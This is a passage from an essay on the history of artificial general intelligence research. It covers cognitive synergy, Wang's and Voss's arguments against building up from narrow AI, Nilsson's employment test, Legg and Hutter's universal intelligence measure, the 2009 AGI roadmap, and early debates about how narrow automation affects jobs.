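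Peter Voss had made a related point about data in *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss 2002). People usually select and format the data before a program receives it, so the additional intelligence, he wrote, "resides in the human, not the software". A narrow program's score therefore overstates what the program contributed. Even the Arabic translation system that Kurzweil admired relied on people to choose the task and supply the translated texts.

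### Slow growth, a dead end or a direct attempt

Goertzel's 2007 paper also describes three ways AI might develop. Narrow AI might gradually become more general, perhaps over centuries. It might reach a dead end. Or researchers working explicitly on AGI might succeed before narrow AI becomes general.

The slow-growth scenario is the same as Kurzweil's, except that general AI arrives much later. Goertzel could therefore accept that narrow AI eventually leads to general AI and still think it foolish to wait for it. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two men is about speed.

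Slow growth and a dead end are also hard to tell apart while they are happening, because in both cases companies keep releasing new programs that each do one thing well. But the human work needed for each new task should fall if there is slow growth and stay about the same if there is a dead end. A record of person-years per task, kept over a decade or two, would therefore be better evidence than any list of products.

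In a talk that appeared the same year, Goertzel (2007) said that one of the big lessons of four or five decades of research was how little progress in narrow AI had contributed to general AI. By his account, people in the 1960s thought that programs like Deep Blue, Google or the mathematics software Mathematica would be big steps towards programs that can really think. Such programs had turned out to be useful tools and sources of insight, but he did not think it accurate to call them stepping stones.

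This history is only limited evidence. By 2007 nobody had reached general AI by any route, so nobody could say which earlier work would contribute to it.

Pennachin and Goertzel reported that direct attempts had no better record. Doug Lenat began Cyc in the mid-1980s to reach true AI by writing down all of common sense in formal logic. The project produced a useful knowledge base and a specialised inference engine. Soar, Allen Newell's attempt at a unified theory of the mind, had in their view retreated to experiments in limited domains. They blamed the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation project on the lack of any theory of mind behind it, and complained that other researchers had wrongly concluded that integrated AGI was a bad idea. That conclusion was fairly reasonable on the evidence. However, these cases do count against Kurzweil's trend, because the projects set out to be general and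 became narrower.

### Cognitive synergy

Goertzel also explained why unfinished AGI systems perform so poorly with what he called cognitive synergy, the claim that the parts of a mind work well only when they help one another. A partly complete system therefore shows little of its final ability. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2017) describes several processes that control the same system and help each other past bottlenecks. Each kind of memory, such as memory for facts, skills or past events, has its own way of creating knowledge and its own combinatorial explosion, meaning that the possibilities multiply faster than the system can search them.

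A robot trying to open a jammed door may have millions of chains of inference to try if it reasons only from general facts about doors. A memory of a similar door it once encountered could cut these to a handful. Without that memory, the robot may never finish reasoning at all.

In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (2011), Goertzel and Wigmore illustrate the claim with an imaginary AGI made of ten components. It has human-level intelligence with all ten, is dramatically impaired with eight, and may hardly be able to do anything with six or seven. They stress that nobody has a real list of ten components, and that there are probably many routes to AGI.

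In a system whose parts add up, eight parts out of ten give 80% of full performance and six give 60%. If instead every missing part cuts performance to a third of what it would have been, eight parts give about 11% and six give about 1%.

Goertzel and Wigmore then add a stronger hypothesis, which they call tricky cognitive synergy. They suppose that for any task, some system far simpler than six of the ten components does the task better than those six. One reason might be that a component needs extra flexibility to work with many others, which makes it more complicated and harder to build. In their own work on OpenCog, an AGI project that grew out of Novamente, they had found that fitting a process tightly to the others usually took more work than preparing a similar process for use on its own.

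Taken with the isolation argument, this means that parts designed for a general system do badly on their own, even though parts designed to work alone are hard to fit into such a system. Narrow AI should then outperform unfinished AGI systems on every single task until somebody has nearly finished an AGI. Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that developers "shouldn't worry all that much about producing compelling intermediary results".

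### What could count against it

An outsider could reasonably ask what evidence would count against such a claim. A team that is 60% of the way along the right path has as little to show as a team on the wrong path. In the notation used earlier for chess, the probability of poor results is close to 1 on either hypothesis, so the ratio is close to 1 and poor results barely change the odds. This protects an AGI project from criticism, but it also means that sponsors have little reason for confidence beyond the theory itself.

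Goertzel and Wigmore acknowledged that they had proved nothing, and said they would love to have a rigorous test to persuade sceptics and funders. The situation had not improved much three years later, when Goertzel (2014) called measures of partial progress controversial and problematic, but measures of the final achievement relatively straightforward.

The claim can be tested, though. Cognitive synergy predicts that two processes working together will get past obstacles that stop either alone, and a researcher can check this with two components long before there are ten. She would run each process separately on a set of problems, then run them together with the same total computing time, and compare the results. If pair after pair showed no gain, that would count against the claim. Goertzel hoped his formal model would help people evaluate how much synergy actual designs have.

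Goertzel and Wigmore suggested that two thirds of an AGI might be as little use as two thirds of a human brain. Tom Michael, a neuropsychologist, commented on their post that damage to any of several brain areas can impair working memory, because those areas have to work together. Henry Molaison, however, lost most of one memory system and kept much of his general ability. After a surgeon removed part of both his temporal lobes in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he did at least as well on intelligence tests as before. He had acquired most of his knowledge before the operation, so his case is better evidence about what a mind needs to keep working than about what is needed to build one.

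The strongest evidence against cognitive synergy would be a system that became general as one method steadily improved, and that was useful at every stage.

The AGI researcher Richard Loosemore, replying to the same post, was more pessimistic. He argued that a slight improvement in behaviour may require an enormous and perhaps unfindable change in the underlying mechanism, so a team could get stuck without knowing why. He proposed staying as close as possible to the human design, since evolution had already found a region of possible designs where small changes have small effects. Goertzel agreed that the difficulty existed inside components as well as between them, but thought careful analysis could find designs that work. In a text published by IIIM, an Icelandic research institute, he conjectured that the right combination of learning and memory components, in a suitable environment, could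 produce robust childlike intelligence. He said few people had tried such close integration because it is so difficult. The designer has to choose each component while anticipating structures that will appear only once the whole system is running.

### Wang's general-purpose core

Wang reached a similar conclusion about narrow AI from a different starting point. He defines intelligence as a general-purpose ability to adapt to the environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system has limited time and memory, must accept new tasks at any moment and respond in real time, and learns from its own experience. By this definition, using a method that gives the best answer with the resources available is ordinary computer science, so the checkers program that cannot lose is not AI.

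With this definition, Wang can also easily answer an objection that he and Goertzel took up in their introduction to the 2006 workshop's proceedings, that general-purpose systems are not as good as special-purpose ones. In his own 2006 paper, he agrees that the most efficient solutions are almost always specific to a problem, and says that where a conventional solution exists, it is always better than one found by AI. But a system with only problem-specific solutions can't handle a new problem, even one similar to the old ones.

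Wang compares general intelligence to a pair of hands. For any job, people can design a better tool than bare hands, but no bundle of tools can replace the hands. In the system he proposes, a general core has a description of when each special-purpose tool applies and what it should achieve. The core picks a tool, runs it and checks the result. If no tool fits, the core works on the problem itself and accepts a merely adequate answer. Narrow AI could therefore be very useful to an AGI without having led to one, since Wang plans to add these tools once the core is mostly finished.

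Wang also rejects the idea that general solutions will emerge once AI has solved enough specific problems. A problem-specific program mixes general principles with tricks for its own domain, and he thinks separating them is very difficult, if not impossible. Deep Blue's evaluation function is a fair example. "Impossible" goes too far, since researchers do separate methods from their first uses. Hidden Markov models, a statistical technique that had worked well in speech recognition, later helped biologists find genes in DNA. But this transfers one technique at a time, and a collection of techniques doesn't include a way to choose among them for an unfamiliar problem.

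Wang's objection to dividing the mind into functions is more radical. He writes that we can grow a tree but can't generate a leaf alone, although a leaf is only a small part of a tree. He believes that reasoning, learning and planning are aspects of a single mechanism, and that reproducing them all together may therefore be simpler than reproducing one. He designed NARS accordingly. Its language, rules of inference and control mechanism contain no domain-specific knowledge, so it has to learn about each domain from experience.

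The comparison with a tree shows that such a thing is possible, but not that the mind is an example. Engineers had produced decent speech recognition without building the rest of a mind. Wang would probably answer, as he does about analogy, that a function specified in isolation is often quite different from its natural form in the human mind. This is plausible for analogy but less obviously true for turning sound into words, and he gives no way to tell in advance which functions it applies to.

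### Hybrid, integrated and unified designs

In the outline of a June 2007 talk in Shanghai, Wang acknowledged that AGI projects also have to divide the problem into subproblems and solve them one by one. He sorted the projects into three strategies by how they do this. For the integrated strategy, his overview of the field cites a paper by Newell, who had complained in 1973 that psychologists were settling one small question after another without getting closer to a theory of the mind. Another of Wang's pages, *Objective and Strategy*, cites Goertzel's cognitive synergy instead.

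| Strategy | Order of work | Argument for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Develop individual functions first, then connect them | Brachman's presidential address | The theories and techniques may be incompatible |
| Integrated | Design the architecture first, then modules to fit it | Newell on piecemeal psychology; Goertzel on cognitive synergy | Isolating, specifying and coordinating the functions |
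| Unified | Start from a core based on one technique, then extend it | Wang | One technique may not be versatile enough |

Only the hybrid strategy can use existing narrow programs largely unchanged. Novamente followed the integrated strategy, and its builders needed a common way to represent knowledge before they could use ideas from different schools of AI. NARS follows the unified strategy and keeps other programs outside its core.

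Wang and Goertzel agreed that narrow systems would not add up to general AI, but they disagreed about what to build instead. Wang held that different techniques rest on different assumptions, which makes it hard to combine them consistently and efficiently. This criticism applies to Goertzel's project as well as to mainstream AI. But if cognitive synergy depends on several distinct learning processes, a core with a single mechanism may lack something essential.

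### Voss's direct path

In 2002, Voss made a more practical case for skipping narrow AI. He argued that a system with general intelligence can learn any specialised skill, as humans prove, but that a specialised system cannot learn to be general. He therefore thought it better to solve the problem of learning once than to engineer a solution for every domain.

Voss said that people new to the subject often told him that surely everyone in AI was already working towards general intelligence. Wang and Goertzel list a similar objection, that existing AI includes AGI. Voss accepted that research on specific domains would eventually converge with AGI, but expected the process to be long and inefficient without deliberate guidance. He said that very little work was going into what general intelligence is, what it requires and how to achieve it. Wang's paper supports this answer, describing most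 mainstream research as valuable science that is specific to a domain and assumes enough knowledge or resources. In *Introduction*, the first chapter of a 2012 book, Wang and Goertzel described AGI research as concerned with an ability to generalise broadly to fundamentally new areas, which most AI projects of the 2000s did not aim for.

In his 2007 talk, Goertzel guessed that at least 50 of 2,000 people at an AI conference (2.5%) were now interested in talking about human-level intelligence. He considered this progress, because five years earlier the mainstream conferences had held no sessions on the subject.

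Voss wrote that Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if IBM had also designed it to learn language, direct air traffic and make medical diagnoses. Competing at a single task therefore pushes builders away from general designs, and he advised AGI developers not to try to match specialised programs. He said they should build small, crude prototypes and test them in virtual worlds, which are much cheaper than robots. (Goertzel's 2007 paper also discusses a scenario in which human-level AI first arrives through AI systems that operate in virtual worlds and are quite unlike people.) Voss thought language and formal logic could wait until a system could learn as well as a higher animal or a young child, because he considered the step from there to adult human thought modest.

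Voss's own company was building such a prototype. In one planned test, a simulated security monitor had to learn a building's normal appearance by watching it, and raise the alarm at anything unfamiliar. It also had to adapt to a different building without reprogramming. The software ran on an ordinary PC with 512 megabytes of memory, and Voss believed that the hardware and software technology of 2002 was adequate for practical AGI.

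Voss had argued that the direct path to AGI would be quicker, but nobody has built a general system on a machine of that size, and in 2023 he was still explaining why AGI had not arrived. A shortage of people and money may be part of the reason. Still, twenty years without a clear success is some evidence against his claim, even if cognitive synergy would lead one to expect poor results along the way.

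### Veterans' complaints and the mainstream reply

Some of the most eminent people in AI shared the community's dissatisfaction. In an interview in a 1997 book about HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, Marvin Minsky said that only a small community had concentrated on general intelligence, and that no one had tried to make a thinking machine. The abstract of Goertzel and Pennachin's book opens with this remark. Minsky added that AI had produced dumb specialists in small domains. His claim that no one had tried is hard to reconcile with the General Problem Solver, Soar or Cyc, but his complaint about where the field had put its effort was fair.

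John McCarthy, who had compared computer chess to racing fruit flies, made a similar argument in *From Here to Human-Level AI* (2007). He thought that slow progress, and the demand to exploit whatever already worked, had led many researchers to redefine AI in ways that left people to do part of the job, which a human-level program would have to do itself. This is very close to what Goertzel said about programmers and Voss about data, and McCarthy had no stake in their projects. Brachman, in his address to AAAI, and Nils Nilsson, who in 2005 proposed judging AI by the share of human jobs it could do, also wanted the field to return to its original goal. The three differed on how to do that, and none of them was endorsing Novamente or NARS.

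Wang notes that many other researchers took the turn to specific, manageable problems as a sign that the field had matured, and cites a 2000 survey of opinions by Marti Hearst and Haym Hirsh. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig also welcomed the change in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook of the period. They approved of basing claims on theorems or hard experimental evidence rather than intuition. One case they gave was speech recognition. In the 1970s researchers tried many designs and often demonstrated them on a few selected examples. Later they trained statistical models on large collections of real speech, and performance improved steadily.

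This reply is serious because, when a task is narrow, a researcher can publish an error rate, a rival can try to beat it, and the field drops the ideas that do worse. The AGI community had nothing comparable. Pennachin and Goertzel could not say which of the contradictory designs in their book were wrong. Voss admitted that the field had no agreed definitions of low-level general intelligence, let alone measures of it.

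Even a good measurement shows progress only on the thing it measures. The error rate for speech recognition can fall for thirty years without showing whether the method brings anyone closer to a system that can learn an unfamiliar job. To find out, researchers needed a test that nobody could pass with a narrow program built specially for it. Goertzel and Wigmore came to suspect that there might be no such test for systems only part of the way to AGI.

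## Tests meant to tell a general system from a narrow one, 2005 to 2012

Anyone who knows what a test contains can build a program for it, as IBM's engineers did for chess. Researchers also had a poor record of predicting which tasks a narrow program could manage.

Setting several tasks instead of one does not ensure that a test measures general ability. Psychologists put number sequences, patterns of shapes and verbal analogies in IQ tests because a person who does well on them will probably do well at much else. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, pointed out that this assumes the test-taker is not just a collection of special algorithms for answering IQ questions. A computer could be just such a collection, and might get a respectable score while being next to useless at everything else.

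The Turing test had been open to similar tricks. In the Loebner competition, which ran it with restricted conversation, the most successful programs concentrated on faking human fallibility. At least one human was taken for a machine, and a judge explained that no human would know that much about Shakespeare. Tricks worked less well in the unrestricted test, but programs were so far from passing it that it gave researchers little guidance. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, looked for tests that would help AI researchers make progress. Such a test had to give some credit to general systems that were far from finished.

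### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson proposed a replacement for the Turing test in the same 2005 issue of *AI Magazine*. He called it the employment test, and Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the main passage. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Progress is a fraction:

score = jobs that machines can do acceptably ÷ jobs on the list

Nilsson's examples include paralegal, dishwasher, geographer, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. He took them from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 jobs. Each job adds about 0.07 percentage points to the score, so dishwashing counts as much as geography. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those jobs.

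According to *What is AGI?* (2013), an explanatory post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nilsson also decided that a system only had to be able to automate a job, whether or not employers used it to do so. One reason was that many existing jobs would disappear anyway, as making buggy whips had. The change was sensible, because whether a hotel replaces its receptionist depends on wages, the law and the guests as well as on AI.

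Nobody designed these jobs to suit a computer, and most combine different tasks. A receptionist answers the phone but also has to deal with a visitor who has come to the wrong building or fainted in the lobby. A program that did the whole job acceptably would already be much less narrow than Deep Blue.

The score still can't separate a general system from a large enough collection of narrow ones. A single system that had learned every job would get 100%, but so would 1,500 programs that each did one job. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes Nilsson arguing against pursuing automation through special-purpose systems and in favour of "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. He would start with a system that had minimal, although extensive, built-in capabilities, including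 the ability to improve through learning.

This is close to Voss's argument for solving the learning problem once. If a team needed 50 person-years to engineer a program for each job, the whole list would take 75,000 person-years, whereas an educable system, after it was built, would only need to be taught the jobs. Nilsson's fraction doesn't measure how much human help each job took, so examiners would have to record that separately.

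MIRI suggested making the test more precise with a fixed list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American lorry driver's licence. Probably no human could pass every exam, but many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them with a lifetime to train for each. An AGI could presumably train itself much faster. On this reading, the test measures the ability to learn, which François Chollet later made the basis of his own measure and of the ARC-AGI puzzles.

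In his lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) was still asking whether some combination of the narrow skills AI had tackled, such as game-playing, theorem-proving and speech recognition, would "add up to" human-level AI. He asked the same about general processes such as search, planning and learning. Educating simple, childlike programs was one of six approaches he listed, with Cassimatis's cognitive substrate and Lenat's Cyc among the examples. He did not say which approach would succeed, and told his audience they would have to wait and see.

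Later researchers who used jobs to measure AI usually broke them into tasks. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* describes two exploratory studies in which experts rated AI and robotics on 13 tasks from six occupations. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations from workers, covering over 3,000 tasks from their own kinds of job. They included only tasks that a system can do in text, which excludes the dishwasher's work and most of the roofer's helper's. Breaking up jobs makes scoring far easier, but it removes the need for one worker to do all the tasks and decide which of them needs doing, which was part of what made Nilsson's test demanding.

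### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine, whatever its body, senses or purpose. They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, took the common element to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as a formula.

They begin with an agent, which takes the test, and an environment, which is everything the agent deals with. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, but a player who keeps count will notice if the coins are biased and change the guess. The agent's goal is always to collect as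 much reward as possible, but what earns reward differs between environments, so the same framework covers chess, a maze or a day's housekeeping.

The universal intelligence of an agent is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.
- π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule giving the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
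- μ is one environment, a rule giving the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer called the reference machine.

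A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because a program that prints it usually has to be about as long as the string. The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives each environment a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity. The weights sum to at most 1, so Υ also lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter could not weight the environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone who is asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The more complicated formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Examiners mark 10 as correct, so they already treat the razor as part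 of intelligence. Under Legg and Hutter's weighting, agents that prefer simple explanations get higher scores on average.

Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. Its V is very high for chess, but chess is complex enough to get little weight, and its V is low everywhere else because it only plays chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial learning program that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten the program takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would play chess very badly, but it can learn some regularity in a great many environments.

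They also show that the score rises as such a program becomes more flexible. An agent that considers only the next reward will sit at the bottom of a playground slide, where resting earns a small reward, and never climb for the larger reward of sliding down. An agent that looks two rewards ahead will climb, and in general it scores higher. Hutter's AIXI, the perfect agent that no computer can run, has the highest score.

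### A worked example

The weights matter more than they appear to in the case of Deep Blue. In a world with only three environments, A, B and C, whose complexities are 2, 3 and 5 bits, the weights would be 2^(−2) = 0.25, 2^(−3) = 0.125 and 2^(−5) ≈ 0.031.

| Agent | V in A | V in B | V in C | Υ | Score if all three counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.333 |
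| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.203 | 0.5 |
| Specialist in A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.333 |

The generalist easily beats the specialist in C, which is in the same position as Deep Blue, but loses to the equally narrow specialist in A. To beat the specialist in A, the generalist would have to score more than about 0.62 in every environment. If the environments were weighted equally, the generalist would beat both specialists. An agent therefore loses little by being narrow if its one environment is simple enough, so the formula does not penalise narrowness as such.

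Legg and Hutter could fairly reply that the real sum has infinitely many environments, so a specialist in any one of them misses nearly all the rest. That reply works against Deep Blue, since if the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, its weight would be a decimal with about 300 zeros after the point. But driving, nursing and every other activity on Nilsson's list would also have tiny weights. Complex environments matter collectively because there are so many of them, but the ones people care about are a minute share. Legg and Hutter themselves wondered whether a human would score very highly compared with some machine learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. Five years later, Adams and colleagues made the related criticism that human intelligence is strong but biased towards the kind of environment in which it develops,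 and that nobody had formally described that kind of environment in any detail.

### Objections to the formula and the replies

K cannot be computed. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell which of those will ever finish running. So nobody can calculate Υ exactly for a real agent.

Legg and Hutter replied that they had offered a definition and that a practical test was a separate job. They compared their definition with that of a random sequence, which also relies on Kolmogorov complexity. Statisticians can't check a sequence for every possible pattern, so they check for many common ones and accept that they may miss something. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. This is a good defence in a debate about narrow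 AI, because developers could cheat on a fixed list of tasks in the same way.

For a usable test, they suggested generating environments at random and replacing K with a measure that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo had already done this for his C-Test, which asks people or programs to continue sequences such as a, d, g, j (the next letter is m). He had tried it on humans with reasonable results, but the test does not require them to act on an environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, took up the problem for environments that respond to the agent, and acknowledged that building a practical test was not straightforward.

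The choice of reference machine is a more awkward problem, because a program that is short on one machine may be longer on another. The difference is never more than the length of the program that one machine needs to simulate the other. But an extra ten bits divides an environment's weight by about a thousand. In the three-environment example, the two specialists would swap places on a machine where A took 5 bits and C took 2.

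In an extreme case, somebody could design a reference machine on which a one-bit program produces the game of chess. Chess would then have a weight of one half, and Deep Blue might score nearly 0.5, about as well as a generalist that collected half the available reward everywhere. Legg and Hutter would exclude this machine, because they proposed allowing only simple reference machines, and one with chess built in is not simple. They expected the choice among simple machines to have little effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents, and found that natural choices had little effect on the ranking of their simple agents. They admitted that nobody had found an elegant solution to the problem of choosing a reference machine.

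Other critics reject the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but objects to using Occam's razor to justify the formula. The razor is advice about what to believe when several explanations fit. Giving simple environments more weight in a test requires a further argument, which is most convincing if agents really do meet simple environments more often.

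The AGI community also disagreed about whether a definition of intelligence should refer to resources. Pei Wang's definition included limited knowledge and resources, which Legg and Hutter thought was either superfluous or wrong. They argued that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They judged an agent purely by its performance, not by how it worked inside. A gigantic table of ready-made answers would therefore count as highly intelligent if it did well in enough environments, and by the same reasoning, so would a gigantic collection of narrow programs.

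### The AGI roadmap

The most organised attempt at a practical test came from a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. Twelve authors, including Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel, published the resulting roadmap to human-level AGI in *AI Magazine* in 2012. They took their goal from Nilsson's essay and said a pragmatic, high-level goal was the best they could agree on at that stage.

Adams and colleagues started from a list of requirements by John Laird and Robert Wray. One of these, that new tasks must not require anyone to reprogram the agent, bears directly on the argument about who does the generalising. The agent may still change its own structure freely. An examiner can't check this requirement from a score alone, and would also have to know what the developers did between tasks. Adams and colleagues added their own requirement that the environment be open, so that an agent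 can't rely on a fixed library of objects and events.

They then mapped human development along two axes. One follows Jean Piaget's stages, from the infant's senses and movements to the adolescent's abstract reasoning. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's work on how children learn from other people and from their culture's tools. They placed scenarios on this map. Each scenario combined a set of tasks with a place to do them.

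| Scenario | What the system has to do | What makes it hard to prepare a narrow program |
|---|---|---|
| General video-game learning | Learn many games from picture, sound and score | Some games are unknown to the developers |
| Preschool | Play, build and talk with a teacher, as a robot or in a virtual world | The activities mix movement, language and social life |
| Reading | Work through the school reading curriculum and pass its assessments | Later stages include judging an author's purpose and fairness |
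| Story and scene comprehension | Retell a story as a film sequence, or a film in words | It has to connect language with what it sees |
| School | Attend a real high school class through a virtual character | Examiners also judge how it solves problems and gets on with others |
| Wozniak test | Make coffee in a stranger's house | Every kitchen is different |

The authors counted seven scenarios. Besides these six, the map shows Nilsson's human-level AGI at the far corner, as the destination.

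In some cases, they allowed human helpers to stand in for missing abilities. In the school scenario, hidden staff could do the speech recognition if necessary, without the students knowing. This let a team working on reasoning start before others had solved perception. But a success would show less than it seemed to, since people might have done much of the work.

The Wozniak test came from a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the roadmap's version, the robot knocks, explains itself, finds the kitchen and equipment, and makes coffee to the householder's taste. It may ask questions but gets no physical help. A team could give it a database of every coffee maker ever sold, but could not realistically program the movements for each one in every kitchen. The authors thought a ten-year-old could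 do the task in most homes after a week's practice, and that cheating would be extremely difficult.

That may be right, but similar confidence had been misplaced before. MIRI cites the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1976 that a grandmaster-strength chess program would bring us "within an ace" of ultra-intelligent machines. It adds that a scientist in the 1960s might well have taken a working driverless car as a sign of AGI, without imagining that Google would first map almost every road in precise detail.

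### The big switch statement

To guard against tasks that suited only one environment, the authors listed 14 areas of human ability: perception, memory, attention, social interaction, planning, motivation, actuation (acting on the physical world), reasoning, communication, learning, modelling oneself and others, emotion, building and creation, and quantity. They called the list intuitive rather than rigorous, and required the tasks for any scenario to cover all 14 areas. They chose not to put the areas in order, because rival projects tackled them in different orders. Researchers in developmental robotics usually wanted perception and movement before language, while those who worked with logic often preferred the reverse.

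One sample task tests whether the agent understands what others believe. Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam watches. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam returns, the agent has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. A programmer could easily write a program that handles only this story.

The authors knew that a long list of tasks had this weakness. The obvious way to cheat is to write a narrow program for each task, plus a simple harness that identifies the task and runs the matching program. The authors called this a "big switch statement", after the programming instruction that picks one of many pieces of code to run. Their main defence was to set a few dozen related tasks, each defined fairly broadly, in an environment that the developers hadn't seen, such as an arbitrary preschool or textbook. Many of the 14 areas also involve learning, so even a switch would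 have to choose among programs that could learn a good deal. The authors did not rule out that human intelligence is something like a big switch statement, but they did not want to encourage people to build one.

MIRI's discussion of a similar system, which it calls "Kludge AI", shows why tests of generality have to rely so heavily on learning. A system that combined the best narrow programs of the time would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. Apart from the superhuman abilities, individual people have much the same profile. The system's abilities would probably also improve together if it got more hardware, much as different mental abilities are correlated in humans. But it still might not be able to learn anything outside its collection, so it could have quite humanlike scores on familiar tasks without being general.

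### A shared goal without a shared test

The community agreed on a broad goal but not on a test. Adams and colleagues wrote that AGI researchers had no consensus on the definition of general intelligence, and that their own list of abilities was most likely neither necessary nor sufficient. They gave ten example tasks and asked others to help write the remaining tasks and the scoring. They did not set up a competition because its organisers would have had to decide which tasks came first, which would have favoured some approaches over others. Researchers surveyed at the 2009 AGI conference also disagreed about milestones.

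The roadmap included a rough scale of progress. A system that did well on tasks covering a quarter of the areas, in several scenarios, would represent interesting progress. Half would be very substantial progress, and 90% would mean that its creators were close to general AI. This scale is hard to reconcile with the theory of cognitive synergy that Goertzel, who co-wrote the roadmap, had defended with Jared Wigmore in 2011. If a mind with six of its ten parts can hardly do anything, a team on the right path could spend years below the first mark and then pass all three in quick succession. Meanwhile, a team whose system just switched between separate narrow programs for different tasks might score higher.

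A 2013 MIRI post still listed four candidate tests: a version of the Turing test with sound and pictures, the coffee test, a robot that earns a university degree, and Nilsson's employment test. Its author leaned towards Nilsson's test and expected to replace it with a new working definition within 20 years.

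## What narrow systems might do to work and to AI research, 2008 to 2010

A program can change an economy or the pace of research without passing any test of general intelligence. If separate narrow programs took over every job on Nilsson's list, the workers would be unemployed even though nobody had built a general system. Between 2008 and 2010, people debated such effects mostly on blogs, in magazines and on a panel of mainstream AI researchers, rather than at the AGI community's conferences.

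### Machines that help workers and machines that replace them

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, set out the basic economics in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008. An economy depends on many mental tasks, and most are complements, so doing one better makes it more valuable to do the others well. But for any one task, a person and a machine may be substitutes, since there is little point in paying both to do it.

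Hanson pictured tasks as a landscape beside the sea. Gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are on the high ground, where people have the greatest advantage over machines, and machines do the tasks that are under water. As machines become cheaper or smarter, the water rises. People lose the tasks it floods, but the tasks still on dry land become more valuable, so wages may rise or fall. When factories began to mass-produce cars, machinists and car designers earned more, while saddle makers and stable hands earned less.

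Suppose an engineer spends six hours of every project on calculations and two hours with the client, and a program takes over the calculations at almost no cost. The engineer can now finish four projects in the time one used to take. Firms will need more engineers if lower prices bring in six times as many projects, but only half as many engineers if the number of projects just doubles. The program is equally narrow in both cases, so we can't predict what will happen to jobs from its abilities alone.

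Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* had already put the two effects into a simple growth model. In the model, computers first do the few jobs where their advantage is greatest, and human wages rise as computers become more productive. Eventually computers do most jobs, and wages can fall. In 2008 Hanson thought machines had so far displaced relatively few people and had mostly raised the incomes of the rest, but he warned that this need not continue.

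None of this requires general AI, because a separate program could do each flooded task, but the article's more dramatic forecast requires human-level machines. Hanson imagined the water reaching a wide plateau, so that a small rise would flood a huge number of jobs at once. He expected this if the cheapest smart machines were copies of human brains, since these would have roughly human abilities at most tasks. Factories could then make workers far faster than families can raise them, and the cost of a worker would fall with the cost of computing.

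Hanson estimated from the agricultural and industrial revolutions that growth might speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, though two revolutions are very little data. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years, so it would then double every three weeks to three months. The article gives a week to a month, which doesn't match its own factors. The forecast was not about narrow AI. Hanson argued that an improvement in one small sector could not cause such a jump, because even free manufacturing would save less than a tenth of American output.

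### Ford's case that automation needs no general intelligence

Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur in Silicon Valley, thought serious trouble could begin well before anyone built a human-level machine. In his 2009 book *The Lights in the Tunnel*, he argued that most jobs use only a small part of what a person can do. To automate a job, an employer needs only a machine that can do that job.

Ford compared a radiologist with a housekeeper. The radiologist trains for many years, but much of the work is finding patterns in images, which software might learn to do. The housekeeper needs much less training but has to recognise and handle thousands of objects in rooms that are all different. Ford therefore thought the radiologist's work might be easier to automate, and that a university degree would offer less protection from automation than people assumed.

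The comparison is right about training, but it too readily treats one task as the whole job. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and notice when somebody has requested the wrong scan. A narrow image-reading program would take over part of the job, and whether hospitals then employed fewer radiologists would depend on how many more scans doctors ordered.

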